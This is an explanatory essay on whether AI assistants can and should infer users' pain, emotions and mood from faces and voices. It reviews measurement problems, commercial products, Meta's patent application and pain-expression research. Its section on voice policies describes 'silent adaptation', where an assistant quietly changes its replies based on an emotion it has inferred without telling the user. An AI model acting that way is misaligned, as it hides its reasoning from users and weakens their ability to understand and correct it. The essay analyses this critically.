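# Should AI assistants infer users' hidden mental states from faces and voices?

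## What does it mean to infer a mental state from a face or a voice?

An AI assistant with a microphone and a camera takes in the pitch and pace of a user's voice and the movements of their face, as well as their words. Software can use these to estimate what the user feels, such as whether they are in pain, are upset, or have been low for weeks. This is part of affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named in the 1990s. The work on faces draws on the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978 to describe individual facial movements.

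Pain, emotion and mood are all mental states that a person experiences, but inferring one is different from inferring another. Pain can come and go in seconds. Anger and fear are episodes, usually about something. A low mood may last for weeks, and clinicians diagnose depression from symptoms that last at least that long. A cue that works for pain may be useless for sadness, so researchers need to gather evidence for each state separately.

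Suppose a voice assistant with a camera asks a user how their day went, and the user says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, with a tense brow. The voice and face may not match what the user said. Human listeners tend to rely on tone when it conflicts with the words, according to *Sex Differences in Processing Emotional Speech Prosody*, and an assistant built to do the same would conclude that the user is not fine. That conclusion might be right, but it combines three separate claims, each of which can be true while the next is false.

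### Detection, labelling and attribution

Detection is the claim that a movement or sound occurred, such as the brows lowering or the pitch hardly changing. Labelling is the claim that the movement or sound expresses something, as in "a distressed face" or "a sad voice". Attribution is a claim about the person, such as that this user is distressed now.

Detection is the most mechanical of the three claims, but it still goes wrong. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of research on faces and emotion, reports that software matched expert human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit, front-facing images. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. Those algorithms are old, and detection is where better software helps most clearly, but better detection does not strengthen the other two claims.

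Even if the software detects the brow movement correctly, the label "distressed" may be wrong. The user may be squinting because the kitchen light is in their eyes, in which case the movement expresses nothing. A label can also describe the expression correctly but not the user's mental state. If a user imitates their teenage son saying "I'm fine," the delivery may be sullen while the user is amused. Similarly, the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, is known as the sign of authentic happiness, but Barrett and colleagues cite research in which people produced it on purpose while not happy.

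Inferring a feeling from a face is called a *reverse inference* because it runs from an effect back to its supposed cause. An assistant needs p(distress | tense brow), the probability that a user with a tense brow is distressed. Many experiments instead measure p(tense brow | distress), which is how often distressed people tense their brows. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, most people at a funeral wear dark clothes, but someone wearing dark clothes is probably not at a funeral.

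For this reason, Barrett and colleagues recommend describing a facial movement plainly, as "a scowl" rather than "an expression of anger", unless its link to the emotion passes four tests. The movement must occur often when the emotion is present and seldom when it is absent, and this pattern must hold across studies and populations. There must also be independent evidence that the person is in that emotional state, which they say studies of facial expression almost never provide.

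### Action units and prosody

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS) supports detection by breaking facial movements into numbered *action units*, each corresponding to one muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows, unit 4 lowers the brow, and unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips up, as in a smile. Human coders train for many weeks, and experts reach agreement of about 0.80 on individual units, where 1 is perfect.

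The system contains no emotion words. Researchers add those afterwards, from companion guides or from theory. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, found inconsistencies in how researchers translated action units into emotions.

The user's tense brow shows why the added step matters. It is coded as action unit 4, possibly with tightened eyelids. One published list of proposed expressions, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce, includes action unit 4 in the entries for anger, confusion, fear, sadness and pain. The other units in each entry are supposed to distinguish the five, but researchers dispute how well even the full combinations track what people feel. A tense brow on its own could accompany any of the five, or an effort to remember something.

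Voices have no coding scheme as tidy as the one for faces. *Prosody* is how something is said, apart from the words: pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and voice quality. *Music Lessons for the Study of Affect* gives the examples of pitch rising at the end of a question, which conveys meaning, and a verbal threat coming out harsh and clipped, which conveys emotion. A long pause before an answer could be either, since the person may be choosing a word or holding back tears. Software that measures prosody therefore measures a mixture, and has to separate emotion from meaning before it can label anything.

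*The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reviews research on how emotions sound in speech. It starts from an influential 1996 experiment that related 29 acoustic features to 14 emotional states as listeners recognised them. Boredom sounded low, quiet and slow, sadness sounded quiet and thin, and shame sounded quiet. A flat "I'm fine" would resemble all three. These profiles describe what listeners took the speaker to be expressing, so they are evidence about how listeners label emotions. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues had hoped that the following decades of work would yield a definite description of how each emotion sounds, and report with some disappointment that it did not. Part of the trouble is that researchers mostly record actors in laboratories, whose speech differs acoustically from spontaneous speech. Short utterances are also a problem, because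 listeners recognise emotion better as an utterance unfolds, and "I'm fine" lasts only half a second.

### Four reference standards

Only the person having a private experience has direct access to it, so nobody else can directly check whether an attribution is right. *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* quotes the writer Elaine Scarry, who said that a person in pain is certain of it, while "to hear about pain is to have doubt". Every test of a tool therefore compares its output with a stand-in for the experience, called a reference standard. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* lists three for pain: self-report, an observer's assessment, and a stimulus that researchers know to be painful. Research on depression also uses the clinical interview.

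Self-report is what a person says about their own mental state or marks on a scale. Only that person experiences the state directly, and pain researchers often call self-report the gold standard. It establishes what the person is willing and able to report. *AVPENet*, which describes a recent system for estimating pain from faces and sounds, lists some reasons self-reports can be inaccurate: fear of a drug's side effects, a wish to appear stoic, or a benefit from remaining a patient. Some people also cannot put their feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia.

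When a user tells the assistant in the kitchen "I'm fine," that is a self-report. If the tool was validated by its agreement with self-reports, it is odd to use that validation as grounds for overruling one. A defender can answer that people are franker when they rate their feelings for a researcher in confidence than when they reply to a device on the counter. That may be true, but the argument then depends on the original ratings being frank, and a developer would need to show that they were.

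Observers' ratings show how a person looks to others, ideally to trained observers using a checklist. For newborns, or people with advanced dementia who can no longer answer questions, there may be little other evidence. But observers rely on the same outward signs as the software, so a tool that agrees with them may make the same mistakes.

In a clinical interview, a professional asks about topics such as sleep, appetite, interest and hopelessness, and compares the answers with diagnostic criteria. The interview can establish that someone meets the criteria for depression over a period of weeks, but not how they felt at a particular moment. It relies on both the person's self-report and the professional's judgement.

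A known stimulus, such as heat applied to the arm at a set temperature, establishes what happened to the person but not what they felt. Barrett and colleagues note that an electric shock might produce fear, irritation or curiosity. Pain researchers can calibrate the heat to each participant, but they ordinarily do this by asking how much it hurts, so the method again depends on self-report.

Bodily measurements don't solve this problem either. The skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry, and Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure, alone or in combination, that reliably distinguished one emotion from another. So when a developer reports that a tool is "90% accurate", that means 90% agreement with whichever stand-in for the mental state the developer chose.

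How accurate an inference looks can depend heavily on what it is compared with. In *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument*, van der Steen, Westzaan and colleagues (2021) studied 238 nursing-home residents with dementia. Observers, mostly the residents' own physicians in training, scored 15 signs of pain in faces, sounds and body movements. The total scores correlated strongly with a second observer scale (0.72, where 1 is a perfect match). Their correlation with the observers' overall judgement of whether the resident was in pain was 0.28 at a first assessment and 0.41 about two months later. Their correlation with the residents' own reports was below 0.10 both times, which is close to no relationship. Dementia can affect how people communicate pain, which may explain some of the gap. Still, more than four in five residents could say whether they were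 in pain, and van der Steen and colleagues gave the residents' answers priority when choosing a cut-off for the scale.

### Reliability, validity and error rates

A few terms from measurement make these comparisons easier to state. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. *Validity* is how far it captures the thing it is supposed to measure. Two FACS coders who both mark action unit 4 on the user's face are being reliable, and they would be just as reliable if the cause were the kitchen light. (Barrett and colleagues use "reliability" for something else, closer to the term sensitivity below.)

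At the first assessment in the nursing-home study, 197 residents could say whether they were in pain, and 48 of them (24%) said yes. That share is the *base rate*, meaning how common the condition is in the group before anyone applies a test. We can treat a score of 3 or more on the scale as a flag for possible pain.

| | Reported pain | Reported no pain |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 3 or more (flagged) | 33 | 76 |
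| Score below 3 (cleared) | 15 | 73 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 33 of 48, or 69%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 73 of 149, or 49%. Raising the cut-off to 4 increases specificity but lowers sensitivity, because the scale clears more of the residents who reported no pain and misses more of those who reported some. The table also shows the funeral problem, because the scale flagged 69% of the residents who reported pain, but only 30% of those it flagged had reported any.

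These figures all depend on treating self-report as the truth. If the second observer scale is treated as the truth instead, the same cut-off on the same day has a sensitivity of 91%.

### Words, labels and tone

An assistant can respond to "I'm fine" in several technically different ways, and users are unlikely to be able to tell which.

The simplest way to infer a user's mental state is to read their words. Older voice assistants, and some current ones, use what *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a cascade: one program transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third program speaks it. If the language model receives only the transcript, it can't detect a flat voice. Such an assistant can still infer feelings, for instance when a user says they have been crying all week, but it relies on what the user chose to say, and people have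 far more control over their words than over their facial expressions.

A separate emotion classifier is a program that outputs only a label. Microsoft's Emotion API, as Barrett and colleagues described it in their 2019 review, took images of a face and returned confidence scores for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. The company claimed that this would detect what a person was feeling, which presented labelling as attribution. A developer can at least inspect the label, log it, show it to the user, or delete it.

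Some models take in audio and produce speech directly, without a transcript or an emotion label in between. A speaker's tone can affect such a model's reply in the way it affects a person who answers more gently without stopping to think "she sounds sad". *TASTE2* (2026) cites a model, ProsodyLM, that became sensitive to emotion in speech through general pretraining alone, without any instruction about emotion. Tone can affect what a model says as well as how it says it.

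Recognizing a speaker's tone and acting on it are separate abilities, as Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *ParaBridge* when they tested the open model Qwen3-Omni. The model correctly answered about 53% of multiple-choice questions on non-verbal features of speech. But it adjusted its answer to 0% of a set of spoken requests where the speaker's emotion should have changed it. A one-line reminder to attend to how the speaker sounded raised that rate to 29%. Wang and colleagues then trained the model to behave without the reminder as it had with it, using only recordings that involved children's voices, and the rate on the emotional requests rose to 56%. No one taught the model a list of emotions, so a regulator or user would have no particular reason to expect it to store an explicit label such as "distressed: yes".

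One can test the behaviour by keeping the words fixed, changing the tone, and seeing whether the reply changes. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) describes such a test for models that grade other assistants' spoken replies. It checked separately whether a model could name the speaker's emotion, choose the fitting reply once told the emotion in text, and choose it from the audio alone. Some models could do the first two but not the third. People found it hard too. Given a single sentence and two possible replies, human listeners picked the intended one with a median accuracy of 63%, where guessing would give 50%. On a different task, where they had a whole conversation in which the assistant had failed at something the user wanted, they scored between 87% and 94%. The tasks differ in more than length, but the gap suggests that people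 rely heavily on knowing what just happened.

Unless a test holds the words constant, a model can seem to be responding to a voice when it is using only the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on neutral sentences spoken in emotional voices. The best model identified the emotion from audio 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Those models are out of date, and newer ones may do much better.

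A higher score on these tests would still measure only how well a model labels emotions. Miller and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to produce the angry and sad voices, Zhou and colleagues used synthetic voices and two voice actors, and Chen and colleagues took their neutral sentences from acted recordings. In each case, the right answer was the emotion that someone had asked for the voice to express. Even if a model got every item right, its developers would have learned nothing about whether the user in the kitchen was fine.

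## What do AI assistants now do with users' faces and voices?

ChatGPT now processes the sound of a user's voice directly, but OpenAI does not advertise it as detecting emotion. Companies that sell to call centres and tutoring services openly say their products detect emotion, and Meta has applied for a patent on a system that would log a person's moods all day.

### From emotion scores to the GPT-4o demonstration

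Microsoft no longer lets general customers use its Face service to infer emotions. In June 2022 the company announced that it would remove this feature, along with guesses at attributes such as gender and age. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, explained that experts do not agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences may not carry over between regions and groups of people, and that inferring emotions raises privacy concerns.

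Two years later, OpenAI showed an assistant doing something similar on a live stream. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced a model that accepts text, audio, images and video together, and answers speech in about a third of a second on average. Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024) describes a demonstration in which the OpenAI researcher Mark Chen asked for help with his nerves. ChatGPT suggested deep breaths. When Chen hyperventilated into the microphone, it told him to slow down because "you're not a vacuum cleaner". In another demonstration, according to NewsLab, the assistant inferred from a presenter's selfie video that he was happy. VentureBeat reported the same day that GPT-4o can identify a user's emotional state.

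The demonstrations were weaker evidence than that. Chen had already told the assistant he was nervous, so it only had to detect his heavy breathing in the audio, not infer how he felt. The assistant did judge a feeling from the selfie, but a presenter at a product launch has good reason to smile whatever he feels.

That August, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safety tests, set out a policy for two kinds of inference from a voice. *Ungrounded inference* means a conclusion that audio alone could not establish, such as the speaker's intelligence, religion, personality or criminal history. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for these. *Sensitive trait attribution* means a conclusion that audio alone could plausibly establish, such as the speaker's accent or nationality. The model should hedge these answers, as in "they sound like they have a British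 accent". Training raised the share of correct responses across both categories from 60% to 84%.

Neither list includes emotion, though one could argue for putting it in either. Listeners can often agree that a voice sounds sad, as they can about an accent, but audio alone can't show whether the speaker is sad, just as it can't show personality. The hedged wording would at least have separated the label ("you sound sad") from the attribution ("you are sad").

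A larger gap is that both rules apply only to requests. A model could refuse every question about a speaker's feelings and still answer more gently whenever the speaker's voice shook. This is *silent adaptation*, in which an assistant changes its behaviour in response to an inferred state without telling the user. OpenAI's outside testers examined "emotional perception", but the card gives no score for it among the safety results. OpenAI also made many of its spoken test prompts with a speech synthesiser, and warned that such tests may miss changes in behaviour caused by a speaker's intonation or emotional tone.

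### ChatGPT's voice modes in late 2026

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* listed three voice modes at the end of November 2026. Standard is a cascade. Advanced, the older real-time mode, is the only one that accepts live video. Live runs on a newer family of models, GPT-Live. OpenAI will retire Standard and Advanced on December 11 and move their users to Live.

Live accepts still images but not video, so after the change ChatGPT will no longer be able to watch a user's face during a voice conversation unless OpenAI adds video. The change also removes Standard, the only mode that transcribed speech before composing a reply. Users who don't want their tone to influence the answer will have to type, or use dictation and send the edited text. OpenAI deletes Standard's recordings after transcription unless the user has agreed to share them for training, but it keeps audio clips from Live for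 30 days.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Live, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, or stay quiet while they think. In an engineering post, OpenAI acknowledges that its older cascaded systems "ignored cues such as tone and pacing". OpenAI also offers the model to other companies' developers, with more control over how their voice agents speak (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

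None of this is a claim that GPT-Live knows what users feel. It can use a long pause to decide whether to speak, without estimating why the user paused. But the same audio includes the flat tone of "I'm fine", and the model may respond to that tone even if nobody designed it to.

OpenAI has published little about whether its models infer users' emotions or treat users differently because of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists areas that red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave before release) examined, including speaker identification, sensitive traits, self-harm and emotional reliance, but it reports no test of either behavior. It also omits the 2024 rule about when to refuse and when to hedge. OpenAI did score emotional reliance, which concerns users becoming dependent on the assistant. On a deliberately difficult set of prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its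 predecessor 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant.

OpenAI does want ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, to help the default model do this more reliably.

Developers' written rules also treat noticing feelings as sometimes good and sometimes forbidden. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar customers from using its services to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover users at home. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its assistant Claude gives the example of a user who says their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed, and suggests that Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. This seems reasonable, but that user chose to mention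 the boss, and the example offers no guidance on a user who asks calmly worded questions in a shaking voice.

### Products that claim to read emotion

Other companies are more open about what their assistants do. In May 2025, Google told developers that Gemini's live voice interface could detect emotion in a user's voice and respond appropriately.

Valence AI, a San Francisco company, sells emotion detection for live phone calls. Biometric Update's *The rise of emotion as a trust signal* describes how Valence's model turns tone and pacing into structured data, which a voice agent or a call-centre worker can use alongside the transcript. Chloe Duckworth, the company's chief executive, says that voice AI still can't hear "the frustration under a polite request". Valence thus promises to detect feelings that callers have chosen to keep out of their words. It reports 92% accuracy on its own benchmarks,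 but Biometric Update notes that such a figure depends on how many emotions the system has to distinguish and whether the speech is staged.

Valence's customers are usually not the people whose voices its software analyses. A bank could use the result to pass a frightened caller to a specialist, which might stop a fraud. It could also turn the same result into a hidden risk score, and the caller might hear the same polite opening question in either case.

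In China, developers showed consumer products that infer users' emotions or personality at the 2026 World AI Conference. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, describes a machine that produces a "voice personality card" from a short speech, and a ring that monitors its wearer's emotional health. It also describes devices and agents that quietly adjust how they talk based on the emotion they estimate the user is feeling. One tutoring agent bases its teaching decisions on a learner's emotional fluctuations, understanding and record from earlier lessons, and changes its wording and pace to suit. Wang Lin, a co-founder of the company that makes it, calls emotion perception an important part of understanding students. The reporter also found that noise in the hall and visitors' momentary expressions affected the stability and accuracy of such systems.

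### How an estimate changes a spoken reply

Commercial developers rarely publish how an estimate of the user's emotion affects the assistant's reply. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in enough detail to show how this works.

Dindar and colleagues' assistant represents a feeling as two numbers between −1 and 1. *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal* from calm to activated. Anger has low valence and high arousal, while contentment is pleasant and fairly calm. They assign a fixed pair of values to each of twelve named emotions, including "neutral".

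Suppose a webcam is watching the user who says "I'm fine". A separate classifier looks at the face and assigns a probability to each emotion it knows. The system then averages the positions of those emotions, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat{z} = \sum_k p(y_k \mid x)\,\mu(y_k)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p(y_k \mid x)$ is the probability of emotion $y_k$, and $\mu(y_k)$ is that emotion's point on the plane. In a made-up example, "sad" is at (−0.8, −0.4) and "neutral" is at (0, 0). If the classifier gives each a probability of one half, the estimate is (−0.4, −0.2).

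The system writes these two numbers into the language model's instructions, under the words "User emotion". The model uses them and the user's speech to generate a spoken reply, so the estimate can affect both the words and the delivery. Instead of a camera, the system could use a heart monitor, an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity), or a menu where users pick their own emotion, because each of these inputs is converted into the same two numbers.

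The averaging softens the classifier's estimate, but it also discards the difference between an uncertain reading and a mild emotion. Dindar and colleagues argue that it preserves the classifier's uncertainty, but a classifier that divides its probability between "very sad" and "neutral" produces the same numbers as one that assigns all of it to "slightly sad." The language model therefore can't distinguish the two cases, whereas a person who was unsure whether the user was very sad or neutral might ask a question before offering comfort.

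To train the model to use the numbers, Dindar and colleagues built about 18,000 synthetic exchanges, with one AI model writing the text and another speaking it. Roughly 12,000 have an emotional user and a suitable reply, such as reassurance for sadness. The other 6,000 come from 500 neutral requests, each paired with twelve replies, one per emotion. Because the request is the same in all twelve, the model can only match the reply to the emotion by using the supplied numbers. The researchers left the numbers out of a third of the non-neutral examples so that the model would learn to respond without them. But whenever the numbers were included, they were correct, so the model wasn't trained to discount incorrect ones.

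In the first evaluation, another AI model scored replies for empathy from 1 to 5. When the request was neutral and the system received the user's emotion separately, Sympatheia scored 4.37 and the best rival 3.64. When the emotion was audible in the voice and the system did not receive it separately, the scores were nearly equal, at 4.74 for Sympatheia and 4.69 for the best rival. Twenty people also rated replies to neutral requests after reading what the user was supposed to feel. They gave Sympatheia 3.86 and the best rival 3.32.

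Dindar and colleagues then replaced the correct emotion with estimates from sensors and other sources:

| Source of the estimate | Empathy score with estimate | Without estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Face, existing images | 3.64 | 1.92 |
| Written description of feelings | 3.57 | 1.63 |
| Face, live recordings | 3.39 | 1.98 |
| Brain activity (EEG) | 3.14 | 1.75 |
| Eye tracking | 3.05 | 1.75 |
| Heart activity | 2.76 | 1.84 |
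| Skin conductance | 2.74 | 1.84 |

Every source helped, and the written descriptions did about as well as the faces. Small differences between the rows mean little because the rows use different data. Still, an assistant might get much of the benefit without a camera by asking how the user feels.

In the live test, ten people acted emotions on request while saying neutral things to a webcam, and the judge treated the requested emotion as the correct answer. In the other tests, the emotion estimate came from one dataset and the spoken request from another, so the face and the voice came from different exchanges. These experiments show that a reply can reflect an emotion estimate. Like the earlier tests with acted voices, they don't show that the estimate was right or that a real user would have welcomed the reply.

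Errors in the estimate also lower the score. When Dindar and colleagues added random noise to the correct numbers, the score fell from 4.32 to 3.79 at the lowest noise level and to 3.30 at the highest. They interpret the gradual decline as tolerance to noise, though about half of the total loss came at the first step. They acknowledge that the judge and the training data came from the same family of AI models, which may have favoured their system. They also say that privacy and consent need attention before anyone deploys the system.

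### Meta's patent application

Sympatheia uses an estimate of the user's mental state to shape its next reply, while Meta has described a system that would keep such estimates. Meta filed US patent application 2026/0182881 in December 2025, and the patent office published it on July 2, 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). It is an application, although some reports called it a granted patent, and Meta has announced no product based on it. A company spokesperson told 404 Media, which reported the filing in *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*, that Meta often files patents on concepts that "may or may not be implemented".

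The patent application describes a system in which glasses, a phone, a watch or a home speaker records the user's speech, continuously or at set times. Software transcribes the recording and assigns an emotion to each stretch of speech, using the words and sounds such as sighs and laughter. It stores the result with the time, the place and what the user was doing, and produces a summary after a day or a month. The three independent claims, which define the invention at its broadest, cover only the emotional analysis, although the title mentions fitness coaching.

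One sample summary reads "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends." The user could check the count of sighs against the recordings, but the claim about happiness is apparently inferred from things like laughter at dinner, and people also laugh to be polite. Putting the two in one sentence makes the guess seem more credible. The system would also link each emotion to the words it was inferred from, so a user could see why it had recorded them as angry, but not whether they were actually angry.

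Besides the voice, the patent application covers pupil size, blink rate, moisture in the eyes, which posts the user likes and how quickly they switch between apps. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) quotes a passage about matching a happier state to the times when the user takes medication. This could help someone trying a new antidepressant, but it would also store guesses about their mood alongside information about their health, in a log that some versions would keep on company servers.

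Amazon sold a more modest version of this in 2020. The Tone feature of its Halo wristband analysed the wearer's pitch and pace and told them how they came across to others. It processed the recordings on the wearer's phone and deleted them afterwards, but Senator Amy Klobuchar still questioned federal health regulators about the data Halo collected. Amazon left the microphone out of the next model and discontinued the whole line in 2023, without citing privacy as the reason.

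Meta is also testing glasses that photograph the wearer's surroundings every few seconds, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Gil (2026) in *Meta’s Social Media Empire Is Under Siege*. The photographs would let an assistant answer questions such as where the wearer left their keys. Because the cameras face outwards, most of the faces they capture would be other people's, and those people may not know that the glasses are recording.

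## Does a face show how much pain someone feels?

Pain is easier to study than most mental states because researchers can cause it safely and ask people to rate it. They heat a small patch of a volunteer's leg, or move a patient's injured arm, and film the face. They can then compare the person's expression with both the stimulus and the rating. Pain moves the face in recognisable ways, but how much depends on the person as well as the pain.

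### Five movements and a formula

Five facial movements recur in studies of pain. The brows lower (action unit 4), and the muscles around the eyes tighten, which raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes (units 6 and 7). The nose wrinkles or the upper lip rises (units 9 and 10), the mouth opens (units 25 to 27), and the eyes may close for more than half a second (unit 43).

In 2019, Miriam Kunz, a medical psychologist at the University of Augsburg, and her colleagues published a systematic review of 27 experimental and 10 clinical studies of facial movements during pain. Narrowed eyes were the most frequent sign. Laboratory pain and clinical pain produced much the same movements, except that patients closed their eyes more intensely. The other pain-related movements were more common during pain than unrelated movements such as puckering the lips, but each was too infrequent to indicate pain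 on its own.

In 2008, Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon combined four of the five movements into a single score:

$$\text{score} = AU4 + \max(AU6, AU7) + \max(AU9, AU10) + AU43$$

A coder rates each unit from 0 (absent) to 5 (as strong as possible), except for unit 43, which is 1 if the eyes are closed and 0 if they are open. Units 6 and 7 both tighten the ring of muscle around the eye, so the formula uses only the larger of their two ratings to avoid counting one contraction twice. It also uses only the larger of the ratings for units 9 and 10. The total score runs from 0 to 16.

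Suppose a patient lowers their brow at strength 3, raises their cheeks at 2, tightens their eyelids at 4, lifts their upper lip at 2, and closes their eyes. The score is 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10.

How strongly a person's face moves is only loosely linked to how much pain they feel. *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating* (Hayashi, Ikemoto and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which Kunz's group found a correlation of about 0.4 between facial responses and self-reported pain.

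### Different faces for the same pain

The link is loose partly because people show pain with different facial movements. *Faces of clinical pain* (Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues, 2021) analysed videos of 126 people with shoulder pain. A physiotherapist moved each person's sore arm in four directions, as far as it would go or until the person told her to stop. Participants rated their worst pain during each movement, then repeated the procedure after a 20-minute break. The researchers grouped people by which facial movements stood out.

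| Pattern | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed eyes alone | 39% | 42% |
| Narrowed eyes, open mouth | 25% | 13% |
| Narrowed eyes, wrinkled nose or raised lip | 18% | 24% |
| Narrowed eyes, lowered brows, closed eyes | 9% | 10% |
| No visible movement ("stoic") | 9% | 11% |

Some people who were in pain showed no sign of it on their faces. Everyone reported some pain at some point, and the stoic group's pain ratings did not differ significantly from anyone else's. However, each round included only about a dozen stoic people, so the study could have missed a modest difference, and the pain was mild on average (just under 3 out of 10). In an earlier experiment with heat, between 15% and 23% of people were stoic.

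The formula also handles these patterns poorly because it leaves out the mouth. Someone who narrows their eyes at strength 4 and opens their mouth wide scores 4, but may be in as much pain as the patient in the example above, who scored 10. An assistant could try to learn each user's pain face. This would help somewhat, since most people kept the same pattern in both rounds, but 39% switched after a break of only 20 minutes.

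During long periods of pain, even expressive people show it on their faces less than half the time. In *Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states*, Kunz, Chen and colleagues (2023) filmed volunteers in a brain scanner while applying painful heat to their legs for four two-minute periods. The volunteers rated the pain at 78 out of 100 on average, but their faces showed pain for only 142 of the 480 seconds, or about 30% of the time. That count is generous, because any one pain-related movement was enough and the researchers had already excluded people whose faces showed little pain in a practice session. But people lying in a scanner with their heads held in foam may move their faces less than usual.

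The expressions came in bursts that lasted about five seconds on average, with roughly one burst for every 18 seconds of heat. A minute of video would often catch a burst, which a single photograph would usually miss. The volunteers rated each two-minute stretch only once, at the end, so the bursts might have coincided with brief surges of pain that the ratings didn't capture. The scans partly fit that idea, because activity rose during the bursts in brain areas that process pain. But activity also fell in prefrontal areas, which Kunz and colleagues think normally hold expressions back.

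The face seems to carry information about pain that partly differs from what a person reports, perhaps because expressions also serve to get help from others. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* describes a test of whether brain activity that predicts felt pain also predicts the facial expression, again with heat and a scanner. Other researchers had already identified patterns of brain activity associated with pain, including some linked to people's pain ratings. None of these patterns could predict the facial expression.

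### Telling pain from disgust

Most of the movements in the formula also occur in other unpleasant states. Disgust is a hard test case because observers often confuse it with pain. *Pain and Disgust* (Kunz, Peter and colleagues, 2013) compared the two in the same 60 people, using five-second exposures to painful heat and to pictures of things like mouldy toast and vomit. The table shows how many times each movement occurred per 100 trials.

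| Movement | Pain | Disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening around the eyes | 52 | 31 |
| Lowered brows | 24 | 28 |
| Open mouth | 24 | 7 |
| Smile | 17 | 21 |
| Wrinkled nose or raised lip | 8 | 11 |

People smiled more during painful heat than during harmless warmth, so a program that took a smile as a sign of comfort would sometimes be wrong.

People showed pain and disgust with nearly the same facial movements, but in different strengths and combinations. Tightened eyes, alone or with lowered brows, made up almost two-thirds of the facial responses to pain. Lowered brows alone, or a raised lip with or without lowered brows, were more typical of disgust. So if the user who says "I'm fine" has a tense brow and nothing else, the expression fits disgust slightly better than pain.

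Kunz and colleagues conclude that an observer could tell pain from disgust without any other information. Their data support this for averages over many faces, but don't show how often someone could classify a single face correctly. Tightened eyes were only about 1.7 times as frequent in pain as in disgust, and in more than half of the recordings the face made just one movement, so there was no combination to interpret. The formula doesn't use combinations anyway, because it only adds. A disgusted face with brows lowered at strength 4 and the lip raised at 3 would score 7, more than the open-mouthed person in pain who scored 4.

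Pain and emotion often occur together outside the laboratory, as when someone bangs a knee while arguing on the phone. In *Facial representations of complex affective states combining pain and a negative emotion*, Tessier, Mazet and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to create expressions for such situations, both on a virtual character and with their own faces. The expressions for pain mixed with anger or disgust resembled those for pain alone, while fear and sadness changed them more. The expressions were posed, so they show what people think such a mixture looks like. Tessier and colleagues also note that few pain-recognition programs are designed to distinguish pain from negative emotions.

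### How observers misjudge pain

Human observers can use context that the formula ignores, but they miss a great deal from the face alone. Hayashi and colleagues pressed stiff filaments between the fingers of 12 students, using three forces, and filmed their faces. After each press, the students rated their pain from 0 to 100. Three observers then watched the videos and judged whether each face showed no, mild, moderate or severe pain.

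The observers saw no pain 78% of the time when students rated their pain below 30, and still saw none 46% of the time when students rated it at 30 or more. Their judgements were unrelated to the students' ratings in the low range (a correlation of 0.04) but correlated with them in the higher range (0.61). The study was small, but it illustrates how judgements can be reliable without being valid, because the observers agreed with one another almost perfectly while missing the same pain.

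Observers may also focus on the wrong part of the face. Researchers have linked tightening around the eyes to the intensity of pain, and movements of the brows, nose and lip to its unpleasantness. Tessier and colleagues cite recent evidence that observers attend more to the signs of unpleasantness, although pain shows most often around the eyes. In an earlier study by Kunz and a colleague, a short training course on the different facial expressions of pain made people better at distinguishing pain from disgust and from a neutral face.

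People's errors in recognising pain also depend on whose face they see. For *Seeing No Pain*, Mende-Siedlecki, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with 635 people to test whether people recognise pain equally readily on Black and White faces. They used computer-generated male faces so that they could put the same expression on both. In the first experiment, the faces differed only in skin tone. Each face went from neutral (0) to a full expression of pain (1) in eleven steps, and participants answered at each step whether it was in pain. The 140 participants in the analysis, none of them Black, needed a slightly stronger expression to see pain on Black faces (0.345 on average) than on White faces (0.312).

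Participants were slower to see sadness on Black faces than on White ones, but they recognised anger, happiness and fear about equally readily on both. This makes it unlikely that a general difficulty in reading Black faces explains the gap.

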